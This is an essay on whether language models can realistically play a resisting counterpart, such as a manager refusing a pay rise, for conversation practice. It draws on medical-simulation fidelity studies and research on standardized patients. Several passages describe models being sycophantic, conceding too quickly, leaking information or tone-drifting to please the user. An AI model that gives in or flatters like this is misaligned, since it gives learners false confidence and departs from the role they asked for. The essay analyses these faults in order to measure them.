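# Whether language models can play an opponent who resists, and how to measure it

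## Practising against a simulated opponent

A simulated opponent is a character that a language model plays so that someone can rehearse a difficult conversation. The model might play a boss who does not want to pay more, a customer who is shouting, or a patient who half wants to stop drinking. The person practising is the learner, and the character is the counterpart. The scene is the set of instructions for the role-play, which the learner usually writes. It describes who the counterpart is, what they want and what is at issue. The practice is of little use if the counterpart gives in more easily than a real person would. A counterpart can resist by saying no, disputing a point, deflecting it, withholding information or walking out.

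People rehearsed like this long before they had language models. Medical schools use standardized patients, people who play a medical case the same way for every student. Counsellors learning motivational interviewing, a method that draws out a reluctant client's own reasons for change, need a reluctant client to practise with. Salespeople practise on a colleague who pretends to be a sceptical buyer. All of this takes money and other people's time, which is the main argument for using a model. In *Social Skill Training with Large Language Models*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024) listed novice therapists, trainee teachers and nurses, managers and litigators among those who could benefit. They likened the models of 2024 to untrained peers acting out unfamiliar situations. For therapy and other high-risk fields, they wanted a "Standardized Partner", a model as consistent from one student to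 the next as a standardized patient. *Not My Truce* (2026), a study of workplace negotiation, adds humanitarian negotiation to the fields where researchers have tried the idea.

In *Conversation Coach*, Wu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) describe a voice system that more than 40,000 managers at Amazon used over six months, with a peak in the two weeks before review deadlines. The median session lasted 135 seconds. The manager picks an occasion, such as an annual review or a discussion of pay, and an employee profile with a performance history and comments from peers. The manager also picks the employee's temperament (direct, conflict-avoidant or analytical) and reaction to bad news (defensive, withdrawn or distressed). A direct and defensive employee might accuse the manager of raising a problem only "because you don't like me speaking up in meetings", while a withdrawn one might mutter "Sure.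 Whatever you say". After talking aloud with the simulated employee, the manager can ask for feedback on what they said, including whether they revealed anything confidential.

In other systems, a teacher supplies the scenario. *Primer* (Mollick, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software from the Wharton School that interviews an instructor about the lesson and drafts a plan for the instructor to approve. The student then meets a mentor who prepares them, a counterpart with their own goals and constraints, and a coach who reviews what happened.

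Plenty of people use nothing but an ordinary chatbot. The accountants' institute ICAEW, in ICAEW's *How to practise difficult conversations with AI* (2026), advises members to spell out the model's role, the context, their own aim, the tone, the format and the likely difficulties. Anyone who wants pushback has to ask for it, the institute adds, because AI "will often tell you what you want to hear". Miller (2026), in *Gen Z is using ChatGPT to practice salary negotiations and tough conversations*, suggests telling the model to interrupt the way a stressed manager might. (He runs a company that sells this kind of training.)

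### The pay-rise scene

Practising how to ask for more money is one of the oldest uses of the technique. Fortune (2023) tried a ready-made prompt in which ChatGPT played a reporter's manager, graded each of the reporter's answers from A to F, and made the next scenario harder after a good answer. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) introduces Trucey, a prototype that teaches negotiation concepts over several turns and then takes on the personality of the learner's supervisor.

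An invented case of the same kind will serve throughout. Dana earns £50,000 and wants £55,000. In the spring she took over the accounts of a colleague who left, and nobody replaced him. Before she goes to her manager, Martin, she opens a chatbot and writes a scene:

> You are Martin, my manager. You think I do good work but you don't want to give me a rise this year. You can approve up to 3 per cent yourself. Anything more has to go to your director, and you would rather not ask her. I'm going to ask for £55,000. Push back the way you would in real life, and stay in character until I say stop.

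Dana knows some of this and, like most learners, has had to guess the rest. She has also left a lot out, such as how long Martin has been a manager and whether anyone else on the team has asked him for money this month. The model will fill such gaps with whatever is typical, and Ziems and colleagues warn that thin descriptions invite stereotypes. In their example, a "boss" turns out to be a white man because nobody specified otherwise. To protect privacy, ICAEW sensibly tells members who use chatbots from outside the firm to keep names and details vague, but this gives the model less information about the real Martin.

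### How a chat model comes to play a manager

Developers make a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of books, news, code and forum threads. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* likens the result to "an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". To predict how a quarrel on a forum continues, the model needs some representation of what each person wants and how each one writes. It therefore learns to continue a text as any of a great many characters would. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls these characters personas.

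In post-training, developers train the predictor on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" that follows instructions well. They also collect judgements, from people or other models, about which of several answers is better, and adjust the model to make the preferred sort more likely. Marks and colleagues argue that the Assistant is best understood as one more persona, which post-training has refined into someone knowledgeable and helpful, though they are unsure how complete this account is. On this account, Dana is asking a model that developers have shaped to speak as the Assistant to speak as Martin for a while.

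Her scene is text that the model takes into account when it produces the next line, and it makes the most likely line one that a reluctant manager would say. The model itself does not change. Prompting of this kind is the lightest way to alter a model's behaviour, well short of retraining it. The RLHF Book's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* uses the example prompt "Acting as a burnt out employee" and concludes that prompting "gets shockingly far, but not stable".

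### Opponent and user at once

In every message she sends, Dana is both the person Martin is trying not to pay in the scene and the user whom the developers trained the model to help.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its model Claude should behave, distinguishes "principals", on whose behalf Claude acts, from everyone else in a conversation. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party, but "without representing their interests". This rule is easy to apply when Claude bargains for one person against another, but harder in a practice session, where the same person is both the principal and the other party.

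In principle, helping Dana doesn't conflict with having Martin refuse her as the real one would, because she wants to get better at this. The constitution gives some support to this reading, since it treats a user who wants to improve their own abilities differently from one who just wants the work done. The rules that OpenAI (2025) publishes for its models likewise have the assistant comply with a request to role-play without imposing an objective point of view. But the model has to keep to that reading at every turn, while Dana, in good faith, keeps sending the kind of message users send when they want something.

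Sycophancy makes it harder for a model to play an opponent who resists. It means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or of the model's instructions. OpenAI has a rule against it, under which the assistant should be "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". In the rule's worked examples, which concern a definition of the electoral college, a haiku and a question about which president the assistant prefers, the assistant speaks for itself and has a fact or an honest opinion to stick to. But no fact settles whether Martin should pay Dana £55,000. If the model, playing Martin, gives in, it departs from the scene without saying anything false. A model could therefore be careful about facts and still be a very poor negotiating partner.

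Marks and colleagues distinguish faithful from unfaithful actors, though they were discussing a hidden persona who plays the Assistant. A faithful actor sets their own aims aside while in character, while an unfaithful one bends the part to suit themselves, such as an actor playing Hamlet who breaks off to call for higher pay for actors. If Martin finds the money because the Assistant playing him likes to be useful, the performance is unfaithful in this sense. Models may concede for this reason, but there are rival explanations. People who build these systems noticed the behaviour early. Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023) complained in *Rehearsal* of models that "agree too quickly", and Mollick and colleagues still list drifting in character and helping students too quickly among the faults they designed around.

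### Five ways of conceding

A concession is any move by the counterpart toward what the learner wants. It can be in substance, in tone or in the information given, though concessions of money are the most visible.

Martin can settle early. Dana says she has taken on extra accounts, he mentions the budget once, she says she understands but feels strongly about it, and he offers to meet her in the middle at £52,500. That is a 5 per cent rise, and he can approve only 3. Even an offer of 3 per cent would have come too soon, because Dana has not yet given him a reason to concede. A settlement is early when the learner has done little to get it, so counting turns alone won't identify one.

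Martin can also hold firm on money but give away information that nobody asked for. Dana asks whether there is any flexibility. Martin replies that he can only sign off 3 per cent himself, that the director has discretion above that, and that a one-page case from Dana would help him persuade the director. He hasn't offered her any more money, but he has told her his limit, who can exceed it and how to approach them. Dana wrote those limits into the scene herself, but she needed to practise the questioning that would get him to reveal them. *SoCRATES* (2026), a project on testing AI mediators, guards against this in its prompt for a negotiating party, which tells them to pursue their interests "without telegraphing your strategy or priorities directly".

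A simulated opponent's tone can become too warm even if nothing else about the portrayal changes. Martin still says no, but by the fourth exchange he is thanking Dana for her openness and telling her how clearly she has put things. Some managers do talk like that, but the one in Dana's scene would rather not be having this conversation, and he should probably become more curt if she presses him a third time on the same point. Learners who only meet gracious refusals don't get to practise staying composed when the refusal is curt.

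It is harder to notice when the counterpart adopts the learner's framing. Dana says, "We need to talk about the gap between my salary and the market." Martin answers that closing the gap will take time. He has promised nothing, but he has accepted that there is a gap, that her salary should be compared with the market, and that the only open question is when the gap will close. A real manager might well say that he sees no gap, that she is in the middle of her pay band, and that she is asking for an exception. Much of a real negotiation goes into settling whose description of the problem the two sides will use, and here Martin accepts Dana's without her having to argue for it.

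Finally, the simulated counterpart can stay when a real person would leave. If Dana has asked five times, or has hinted that she will go to the director behind his back, the real Martin says he has another meeting and suggests they pick this up in the spring. The simulated Martin answers for as long as she keeps typing, because a chat model replies to every message. The prompt therefore has to give the counterpart a way to leave. The *SoCRATES* prompt includes a marker that a party can use to declare an impasse and end the talks. In the condensed prompt that Wu and colleagues publish, the planned conversation runs from the opening of the meeting to agreement on action items, with no step at which the employee leaves. That is reasonable for an annual review, which employees seldom walk out of, but it would be wrong for a phone call with a customer.

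Each of these can happen without the others. Martin might finish on exactly 3 per cent, as instructed, after an hour in which he explained his constraints, praised her case and accepted her account of the market. Anyone who checked only the final figure would pass him. An opponent can also resist while sounding agreeable. One of the employee types that Wu and colleagues define agrees on the surface while making excuses.

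### Why constant refusal is no better

A simulated Martin who says no to everything is as unlike a real manager as one who caves, so the obvious remedy of making him tougher can go too far. Miller advises telling the model to push back hard, and the prompt that Fortune tried raised the difficulty whenever the learner did well. But real managers sometimes find the money. If Dana points out that she is doing two jobs and that hiring a second person would cost far more than £5,000, the real Martin may well agree to speak to the director. If the simulated one dismisses this just as he dismissed her complaint about rent, she learns that her best argument works no better than her worst. The damage would be even clearer in motivational interviewing, because a simulated client who never voices any reason for change gives the counsellor nothing to draw out.

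The goal is fidelity, meaning how closely the counterpart's behaviour matches that of the real people it stands for. Suppose that 70 of every 100 real managers in Martin's position would turn Dana down at a first meeting. A simulated Martin who refuses in 40 of 100 sessions is 30 percentage points too soft, and one who refuses in all 100 is 30 points too hard. Both are errors in the level of resistance, which is how often the counterpart resists on average.

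A simulated opponent needs responsiveness as well as the right level of resistance. Responsiveness is the extent to which resistance changes with what the learner does and with who the counterpart is. Suppose further that half of the employees who ask have a strong case and half a weak one, and that real managers refuse the strong case 50 times in 100 and the weak case 90 times. The average is still 70. A model that refuses 70 times in 100 whatever it hears matches this average but would teach Dana nothing about how to argue.

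A teacher may have good reasons to make the simulated opponent less realistic. Mollick and colleagues have the counterpart adjust its difficulty to what the student has shown they can do, and a nervous beginner may need an easy Martin before a realistic one. Whoever makes that choice still needs to know how much the easy version differs from the real one.

A tester also has to choose which real people to compare the simulated Martin with. Dana would like a copy of her own manager, but nobody has a record of how he behaves when employees ask him for money, and she will get only one chance to find out. The tester can instead compare Martin with managers in his position who faced requests like hers, including some who gave way and some who ended the meeting.

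## Deciding which parts of the opponent must be realistic

A tester who has found the right managers to compare Martin with still can't make him match them in every respect. Martin is only text in a chat window, whereas real managers have faces, offices and other meetings. Somebody has to decide which of these differences matter. Medical educators have faced the same decision since they began teaching on manikins in the 1960s, and they have run many experiments on it.

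### Kinds of fidelity

Educators at first treated fidelity as a single scale, with a talking, breathing manikin near the top and a plain plastic torso near the bottom. Gent and Kainth (2022) describe in *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* how later writers split the scale into four. Physical fidelity, which they call mechanical, is how closely the equipment looks, feels and handles like the real thing. Environmental fidelity concerns the surroundings, such as the alarms and monitors of an emergency room.

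Definitions of psychological fidelity vary. In *The continuum of simulator-based maritime training and education*, Kim, Sharma and colleagues (2021) take it to mean that trainee ship's officers work on a problem as they would at sea, under similar stress. Sociological fidelity concerns the relations between the people involved. In *Sociological Fidelity in Healthcare Simulation*, Brazil (2022) focuses on power, hierarchy and professional boundaries, and warns that teams may fail to carry lessons back to work if their training ignores these.

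Hierarchy matters a lot in the pay-rise scene because Martin decides when the meeting ends, and Dana still works for him the next morning. Gent and Kainth think a banana skin may be enough for a beginner learning to suture, but they use a difficult conversation as their example of training that needs high sociological fidelity, and suggest actors or standardized patients for it.

*Simulation-based education in urology* (Ritchie, Pacilli and Nataraja, 2023) explains another division, which the simulation researcher Peter Dieckmann and his colleagues proposed. Physical realism is again a matter of equipment. Conceptual realism is whether events make sense to the trainee, so a plastic patient can have it if his blood pressure falls when he bleeds. Emotional or experiential realism concerns what the trainee feels, both in the situation and about the exercise. Martin, played in typed text, has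 almost no physical realism. He is conceptually realistic if his answers follow from his budget and his reluctance to bother the director, and emotionally realistic if Dana feels some of the awkwardness of asking a second time.

### What the simulator has to do

These categories are surprisingly hard to apply to an actual simulator. Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues describe in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* (2014) how they tried to code the fidelity of each simulator for a large review. They could not agree with one another, and individual raters were inconsistent in their own ratings. One rater remarked that the same manikin head might be low-fidelity for putting a tube into the windpipe and high-fidelity for passing one through the nose.

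They recommended replacing the word "fidelity" with two narrower terms. Physical resemblance covers how a simulator looks, sounds, feels and smells. Functional task alignment is the match between what the simulator does and what the real task requires of the learner. They argued that designers should settle functional task alignment before spending money on physical resemblance.

Doctors often use ultrasound to guide a needle into a blood vessel, and the standard example of selective realism is a chicken breast used to practise this. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety in healthcare* (Lamé and Dixon-Woods, 2020) points out that the chicken looks nothing like a patient but reproduces the effect of ultrasound better than an expensive manikin. The learner makes the right movements and sees the right picture on the screen, so the chicken is realistic in the one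 respect that the task depends on. Hamstra and colleagues cite a model made from a coffee cup and drinking straws that was used to teach surgeons how to pass a scope up the tube from the bladder to the kidney. Experts had worked out what the procedure demands before anyone built that model.

Doctors who try both kinds seem to agree with this. In *Simulation for central venous catheterization training*, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) had 53 residents practise placing a catheter in a large vein on two models. One had a lifelike head, neck and torso. The other looked less like a patient but let them carry out the whole procedure without interruption. About 87 per cent preferred the second model for future training, and the residents even rated it higher for overall resemblance, at 3.4 out of 5 against 2.6. These are only opinions about the models, and the researchers did not measure what anyone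 learned.

Some later writers have redefined "fidelity". Pico, Evain and colleagues (2026), in *From Realism to Learner Engagement*, would call a simulation high-fidelity when its features fit the teaching goal, and Ritchie and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios that are highly effective at meeting their objectives. If the word is used this way, high fidelity improves learning by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. For a simulated opponent, it is more useful to test realism and learning separately. A tester can compare Martin with real managers to see whether he behaves like them, and run a separate trial to see whether practising against him helps Dana.

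### Whether more realism teaches more

For manikins and medical procedures, most of the evidence is against paying for more realism. *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviewed 24 studies comparing high- and low-fidelity simulators by how well people performed afterwards. The skills were listening to hearts and lungs, surgical technique, and managing crises such as a cardiac arrest. Both kinds of simulator led to better performance than no training. Nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the more realistic kind, and the average differences were 1 to 2 per cent.

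*The effect of simulator fidelity on procedure skill training* (Lefor, Harada and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 17 randomised studies and found the simpler simulator no worse in 15. In one of these, a free cardboard box taught keyhole surgery as well as equipment priced at €30,000. The two exceptions were studies of inserting an intravenous catheter and joining blood vessels. A small trial can miss a real difference, but the average differences were 1 or 2 per cent, which suggests that any missed difference was small.

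Massoth, Röder and colleagues (2019), in *High-fidelity is not superior to low-fidelity simulation but leads to overconfidence*, studied how realism affects learners' opinion of themselves. They randomly assigned 135 medical students to learn advanced life support either in a mock intensive care unit, with a manikin that had pulses, reacting pupils and a voice, or in an ordinary ward room with a plainer manikin. On a 20-question test, the average score rose from 12 to 16.5 in the intensive care group and from 11.5 to 16 in the ward group. In a filmed resuscitation, the groups did about equally well on most points, and the ward group did better on several. For example, 42 per cent of the ward group kept up chest compressions while preparing the defibrillator, against 21 per cent of the intensive care group.

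Yet 41 per cent of the students who had used the elaborate manikin believed they were better at resuscitation than the other group, though they had never watched that group. The raters knew which group they were scoring, which somewhat weakens the comparison of skills. This matters less for the overconfidence, because the students rated themselves.

A more recent experiment varied only the surroundings. In *When teaching procedures in simulation, do simulation adjuncts translate to better performance?*, Yee, Bambach and colleagues (2025) taught 50 trainee doctors to place a balloon that stops bleeding in the gullet. Everyone used the same model airway, but one group began in a mock emergency room, with alarms sounding and fake blood on a towel, while the other worked at a classroom table. Both groups improved a great deal. About five months later, the classroom group scored higher on skill,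 although the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.163). The experiment gives good reason to doubt that the alarms and blood helped, but only weak reason to think they did harm.

Some evidence favors greater realism. Lamé and Dixon-Woods note that training for obstetric emergencies works better with high-fidelity manikins than with simple dolls. *The Effect of Simulation Fidelity on Transfer of Training for Troubleshooting Professionals* (Doozandeh and Hedayati, 2022) combined 57 experiments, with 1,481 participants, on finding faults in electronic and mechanical systems. Low-fidelity simulators produced the least improvement on the real system. More realism helped trainees who were already skilled, while beginners did best with a medium amount.

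The two researchers used their own judgement to sort both simulators and results into low, medium and high, a kind of coding that Hamstra and colleagues had been unable to do. I would still not dismiss the pair's result, because fault-finding is closer to negotiation than suturing is. The technician tests a component, reads the result and decides what to test next.

Trainees tend to believe that realism helps. In *Authentic roles matter*, Krarup, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 doctors and nurses who had trained in their own intensive care unit in Denmark. 81 per cent thought this training carried over to their work better than training elsewhere, and a few described using what they had learned. But the researchers did not measure performance, and the students in Massoth's trial had also been confident.

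In *Team performance training for medical students* (2020), a study of emergency teams, participants felt more stress and presence and rated the course higher when the simulated patients wore hyper-realistic suits, but they performed better without the suits. The cases also differed, so the suits may not explain the difference in performance. Still, a learner's enthusiasm for a realistic exercise is poor evidence that it taught more.

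### From manikins to managers

These experiments don't show that a crude Martin will do. Researchers took away skin, sounds and furniture, and learners managed without them, but the cheaper simulators kept what students needed to practise on. The plain manikin in Massoth's trial had no reacting pupils, but it still had a chest to compress. The cardboard box still made students steer instruments they could not see directly. The researchers did not test whether a student could learn resuscitation on a manikin whose heart restarts whatever anyone does to it.

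A Martin who gives in to any argument is like that manikin. In persuasion practice, the learner works with the counterpart's reactions. Dana tries a reason, sees how he takes it and chooses what to say next, just as the doctor with the chicken breast watches the screen and moves the needle. If his reactions are wrong, she is practising a different task, even if his voice is convincing. A simulated manager's reactions must therefore be accurate, by the same reasoning that makes plastic skin acceptable on a manikin.

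Learners can also fill some gaps themselves. Simulation teachers speak of a "fiction contract", in which the instructor admits the limits of the exercise and the trainee agrees to treat it as real anyway. Dana can easily imagine a desk and a closed door, but she can't supply Martin's answers, because she is practising to face answers she hasn't chosen. Krarup and colleagues interviewed one person who had been told that a catheter was in place in a baby manikin, without having had to insert it, and who found it hard to engage with the rest of the scenario. A chatbot that announces that Martin is persuaded similarly declares a result that Dana hasn't had to work for.

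Leaving out a reaction may do more harm than leaving out furniture. Ritchie and colleagues describe "negative learning", in which trainees who practice on a manikin that never turns pale or sweats learn to treat those signs as unimportant and overlook them in patients. Similarly, if Martin never gets irritated, Dana may conclude that she can press a manager as often as she likes.

The argument so far rests on the structure of the task, and there is little direct evidence about conversation. Kim and colleagues cite research that links high-fidelity simulators to better interpersonal communication and leadership, but that link doesn't show which part of the realism was responsible. Only trials in which people practice with simulated conversation partners can settle how much accurate reactions help.

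The finding on overconfidence probably carries over, and it may matter more here than in medicine. A lifelike manikin is expensive, so a hospital has to decide to buy one. A language model produces fluent, manager-like sentences at almost no cost, whether or not it makes decisions as a manager would. Dana could practice for an hour against an opponent that sounds like a manager but gives in too easily, and finish feeling thoroughly prepared.

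### A specification for Martin

Gent and Kainth suggest starting with a task alignment analysis, which lists the steps of a skill and what the simulator must do at each one. *Building low-cost simulators for invasive ultrasound-guided procedures using the V-model* (2023) has a table showing what the result can look like for a model used to practise a procedure on the placenta. The fetus needs only "some resemblance" and no heartbeat, but the placenta has to look right on ultrasound and yield a realistic amount of tissue.

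The same exercise for the pay-rise scene gives something like this:

| What Dana practises | What Martin must get right | What may stay rough |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for £55,000 | He is reluctant, and can approve no more than £51,500 himself | The firm's name and its accounts |
| Finding out what stands in the way | He reveals his limit when she asks a good question, and not before | His career and family |
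| Choosing her arguments | Some reasons move him and others do not | How elegantly he puts things |
| Pressing a point | He grows curter when she repeats herself | His face and his office |
| Closing or stopping | He can promise a next step, or end the meeting | Where he is going next |

The third row needs the most detail. Dana's point that a second hire would cost more than her rise should sway this Martin, and so should anything that makes approaching the director less of a nuisance. Complaints about her rent or feeling undervalued should not sway him, though he may respond to them politely.

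The specification should also set how far a good argument can move Martin. He cannot grant £55,000, so the most Dana can win at this meeting is a promise to take her case to the director by a certain date. Pico and colleagues object to scenarios in which a test result that should take 20 minutes arrives in two, because trainees then make decisions that would be wrong on a real ward. Similarly, if Martin returns in his next message with the director's approval, Dana can't practise securing a firm date or coping without a final decision.

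The last two rows need thresholds. He might become curt the third time she makes the same point and leave the fifth time, or sooner if she threatens to go to his boss. As her superior, he should also be able to interrupt her or change the subject.

For details the table leaves out, a simple test is whether changing the detail should change what Dana does. The view from his window fails this test. His years as a manager pass only if they affect what he does, for example because a new manager is more nervous about asking the director for money.

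Which parts must be realistic can depend on what Dana wants to practise. If she needs to find her best argument, typed text is enough. If she dreads the silence after she names her figure, text is a poor choice because it gives her unlimited time to reply, and the opponent needs a voice with realistic pauses. Experienced negotiators may need more of this surface detail than beginners, if the results on fault-finding also apply to conversation.

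Much of the table will be guesswork, so Dana would do better to write two versions of him than one version with a detailed life story. One would worry about cost, and the other about setting a precedent for the rest of the team.

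## How human role-players are trained and checked

Medical schools write a specification like Martin's for each patient that an actor will play, and since the late 1980s researchers have checked how well actors follow it. Most of these standardized patients are lay people (Cleland, Abe and Rethans, 2009, *The use of simulated patients in medical education*). Examiners need them to be consistent because a talkative patient gives a student an easier task than a tight-lipped one with the same illness.

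### From case to performance

Trainers begin with a case. Tamblyn (1989), in *The Use of Standardized Patients in the Measurement of Clinical Competence*, studied examinations at the University of Manitoba and Southern Illinois University, where a teacher chose a real patient for each case and listed the features that mattered for diagnosis and treatment. The lists ranged from 7 features for a severe allergic reaction to 31 for a woman with unexplained jaundice. The trainer then found someone of about the right age and build to learn the part.

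A script also has to specify when the actor says each thing. *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* (Baig, Beran and colleagues, 2014) describes an examination in Alberta for doctors who had qualified abroad. The actor opened with a prepared statement of the complaint, and the script marked other answers to be given only if the candidate asked. Martin's 3 per cent limit is also something to reveal only if asked.

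Before Switzerland's national medical licensing exam, trainers spend five days agreeing on how to perform each script, including how the patient reacts to pain, and they film a model performance. Actors at each site then rehearse from the film in two two-hour sessions. During the exam, trainers watch through one-way mirrors or a live video feed and score the actors item by item. *Simulated patients' role-portrayal in the clinical skills part* (Schnabel, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure and reports five years of results.

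Actors who visit real clinics undercover need much more preparation. In *The social and behavioral influences (SBI) study*, Elias, Shields and colleagues (2017) planned to send actors with a story of lung cancer and severe pain to about 90 doctors in three American states. The doctors had agreed to such visits but would not know which patient was the actor. The researchers wanted to know whether black patients get worse pain treatment than white patients, and whether speaking up helps. If the black and white actors played the part differently, the doctors might treat them differently because of the acting rather than their race.

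Each actor had 50 hours of training and a script that listed the doctor's likely questions and suitable answers. Half the actors played a man who speaks up. He brings a list of questions, voices at least one worry about his treatment and interrupts the doctor at least once. If the doctor has already answered his question, he has a follow-up ready so that he still comes across as someone who asks questions. The team used pilot visits to adjust the part so that he would not seem demanding.

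The paper is a study plan. Trainers were to listen to a recording of each of the first 15 visits within two working days, and to every third visit after that. Actors had to stay at or above a target of 90 per cent on a scale covering the facts, tone of voice, emotion and signs of pain.

The man who speaks up is the closest of these patients to an opponent who resists. His script makes compliance easy to check, because anyone can tell from a recording whether he interrupted. But it also requires him to interrupt an excellent doctor as often as a dismissive one, so his resistance doesn't depend on how the doctor treats him.

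### How closely actors follow the script

Tamblyn had raters check 839 filmed encounters from 1987 and 1988, involving 89 actors. The raters marked each feature on the list as correct or incorrect, leaving out any that the student never asked about or examined. An actor's score was the percentage of the remaining features marked correct. The average score was 90.2 per cent in 1987 and 93.4 per cent in 1988. Only 13 of the 89 actors made no mistakes.

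In the 1988 thesis, the actors got 93.5 per cent of the medical history right, 89.5 per cent of the emotional presentation and 79.4 per cent of the physical signs. Their scores overall and on the history hardly changed across encounters. Accuracy on physical signs fell from 88 per cent in the first three encounters to 76 in the next three and 73 after that, while accuracy on the emotional presentation was lowest in the first three. Later writers, including Baig and colleagues, cite the thesis for a broader claim than it supports, that accuracy starts low, improves and then declines over the day.

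Tamblyn also separated mistakes that an actor made every time from those the actor made only sometimes. She attributed the consistent mistakes to faulty training. In 1987 they made up about a third of the errors overall. The share was 40 per cent at Manitoba, which had never trained standardized patients before, and 22 per cent at Southern Illinois, which had ten years' experience.

Actors who learned the same case together differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and actors who learned it at different universities differed by 5.5, so sharing a trainer did not make actors more alike. Yauger, Konopasky and Battista (2020), in *Reliability in Healthcare Simulation Setting*, relay a useful distinction between reproducibility, which is one actor's consistency from student to student, and replicability, which is the consistency of several actors in one role. By analogy, running Dana's scene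 ten times on one model tests reproducibility, and running it on several models tests replicability.

A second training session seems to help. In 1988, actors with two sessions scored 95.2 per cent and those with one scored 88.3. Those with three scored 91.7, probably because trainers added a session for people who were struggling. The actors were poor judges of their own work. Those who rated their performance as good scored 88.8 per cent, while those who rated it as middling scored 94.3.

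Even students can improve at playing patients. In *Physiotherapy students can be educated to portray realistic patient roles in simulation*, Pritchard, Keating and colleagues (2020) filmed 23 students before and after a 17-hour course. The students' average score rose from 29.1 to 35.6 out of 50. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice elsewhere in their degree.

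The scoring form has five items for accuracy to the written role and five for the quality of the acting, with a separate total for each set. The researchers rewrote the form until three assessors came within one point of each other on every item for three practice films. In the study itself, agreement between the two main assessors still ranged from 0.62 to 0.82, where 1 would be perfect, even though they had helped to write the form.

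The Swiss results look better than any of these. Between 2016 and 2021, 37 trainers used a form called FAIR OSCE to score 1,803 encounters at five sites. (An OSCE is an examination in which candidates move between rooms and do a different task in each.) The form has 20 items on the introduction, the delivery of information, the portrayal and a few other matters, worded to fit any case. Raters mark each item "do not agree", "agree", "completely agree" or not applicable. Schnabel and colleagues report that raters chose "do not agree" in no more than 5 per cent of observations for any item. Scores also rose over the years, though the year of the examination accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation.

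But most of the raters were scoring actors whom they or their colleagues had trained, and the researchers did not report whether two raters would have agreed. A ceiling of 5 per cent per item can also allow failures in most encounters. If an actor failed each of 20 items 5 per cent of the time, independently, about 64 per cent of encounters would contain at least one failure. Schnabel and colleagues suggest scoring the same performances with the authenticity items of an older form, the Maastricht Assessment of Simulated Patients (MaSP), to see whether the scores agree.

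### Actors give things away too

A model that plays Martin may reveal his limit before Dana asks. Trained people make the same mistake. Baig and colleagues filmed 16 actors, four for each of four cases, with six candidates per actor. Two doctors scored the films against the script, and a third settled their disagreements. All the actors had worked in at least one such examination before.

One case was a young woman with acute abdominal pain from an ectopic pregnancy. At the main site, one of the four actors volunteered information about the patient's presenting complaint in all six encounters, while the other three never did. All four volunteered some of the gynaecological history, which points to the diagnosis, at least once. Candidates sitting the same examination therefore differed in how much of the history they had to draw out.

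The published accuracy scores do not show this. The actor who volunteered the most has the highest score of the four, 72 per cent. Her 38 fully accurate points must include her 12 unprompted disclosures, six about the complaint and six about the history. A "yes" on the form normally means that the actor did what the script required, but on these items it means that she spoke without being asked, and the totals count both as accurate.

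Reversing the scoring of the restraint items changes the order. The last column below gives credit for each encounter in which the doctors recorded no disclosure. It also gives credit for not reacting to irrelevant physical tests, because the script required role-players not to react to them.

| Actor at the main site | Volunteered the complaint | Volunteered the gynaecological history | Published accuracy | Accuracy with credit for restraint |
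|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 45% | 72% |
| Second | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 57% | 70% |
| Third | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 72% | 58% |
| Fourth | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6, three of them in part | 63% | 73% |

The third actor falls from first place to last. She may have been following the script, which told everyone to open with a statement of the complaint, and the doctors may have ticked the item for that. If so, the other three left out something they should have said, but in either case the four women played the patient differently.

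A clearer case involved a daughter worried about her father's memory. Five of its nine items recorded information the actor gave without being asked, so an actor who did everything right and volunteered nothing would earn 24 points out of 54, or 44 per cent. Two actors were perfect on the other four items. One scored 28 because she leaked information four times, and the other scored 26 because she leaked twice.

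Baig and colleagues report accuracy between 42 and 89 per cent and contrast it with the 93 per cent in Tamblyn's work. The comparison doesn't hold, because their totals penalise actors for keeping quiet. A trainer who used these totals to choose the best actor for the ectopic pregnancy would pick the one who gave the most away. The counts for individual items are still informative, and they show large differences between actors in the same role, especially in facial expression. (Some of those differences may be due to poor camera angles.)

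A related weakness of Tamblyn's scores is that a correct fact counted as accurate whether the actor volunteered it or the student asked for it. The training never specified which facts to volunteer. In a case of chronic lung disease with pneumonia, the three actors volunteered on average 26, 14 and 4 per cent of the features. Tamblyn recognised the problem and argued that accuracy should include the conditions under which an actor gives information. She suggested that an actor might take pity on a struggling student and offer more, or hold back from one whose manner is unpleasant.

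An actor who pitied a struggling learner would behave much like a model with a habit of helping the user. So it would be unfair to criticise a simulated Martin for an occasional leak by assuming that a human role-player would never have made it. Someone choosing between the two needs to know how often each leaks from the same script.

### Accurate to the script, unlike the patient

An actor could score 100 per cent on any of these fact lists and still not talk the way patients do. The lists in Tamblyn's study came from real cases, but they recorded symptoms and emotions, not how the patient had brought them up. Conversation analysts study how people raise such things by transcribing recordings in fine detail, including pauses and hesitations, and working out what each speaker is doing with each turn.

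*Can humans simulate talking like other humans?* (Stokoe, Sikveland and colleagues, 2020) compared 63 calls from pet owners to veterinary practices with 48 calls from mystery shoppers, people paid to pose as customers. Most owners wanted an appointment, and they often explained why. One was "a bit worried about my puppy". The mystery shoppers asked almost only for information, mainly prices. None made an appointment or mentioned the animal's health when explaining the call. Their longest call lasted 2 minutes 36 seconds, while the owners' longest lasted 6 minutes 29 seconds.

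The mystery shoppers asked about prices without a script telling them to. The researchers thought they differed from real owners because they had no sick animal and nothing at stake in the answer. The receptionists didn't know which calls were fake, so they weren't acting. A better brief might have led the shoppers to ask for some appointments, but its writer would have needed to know what real owners ask for, since the shoppers' own idea of a customer was evidently a poor guide.

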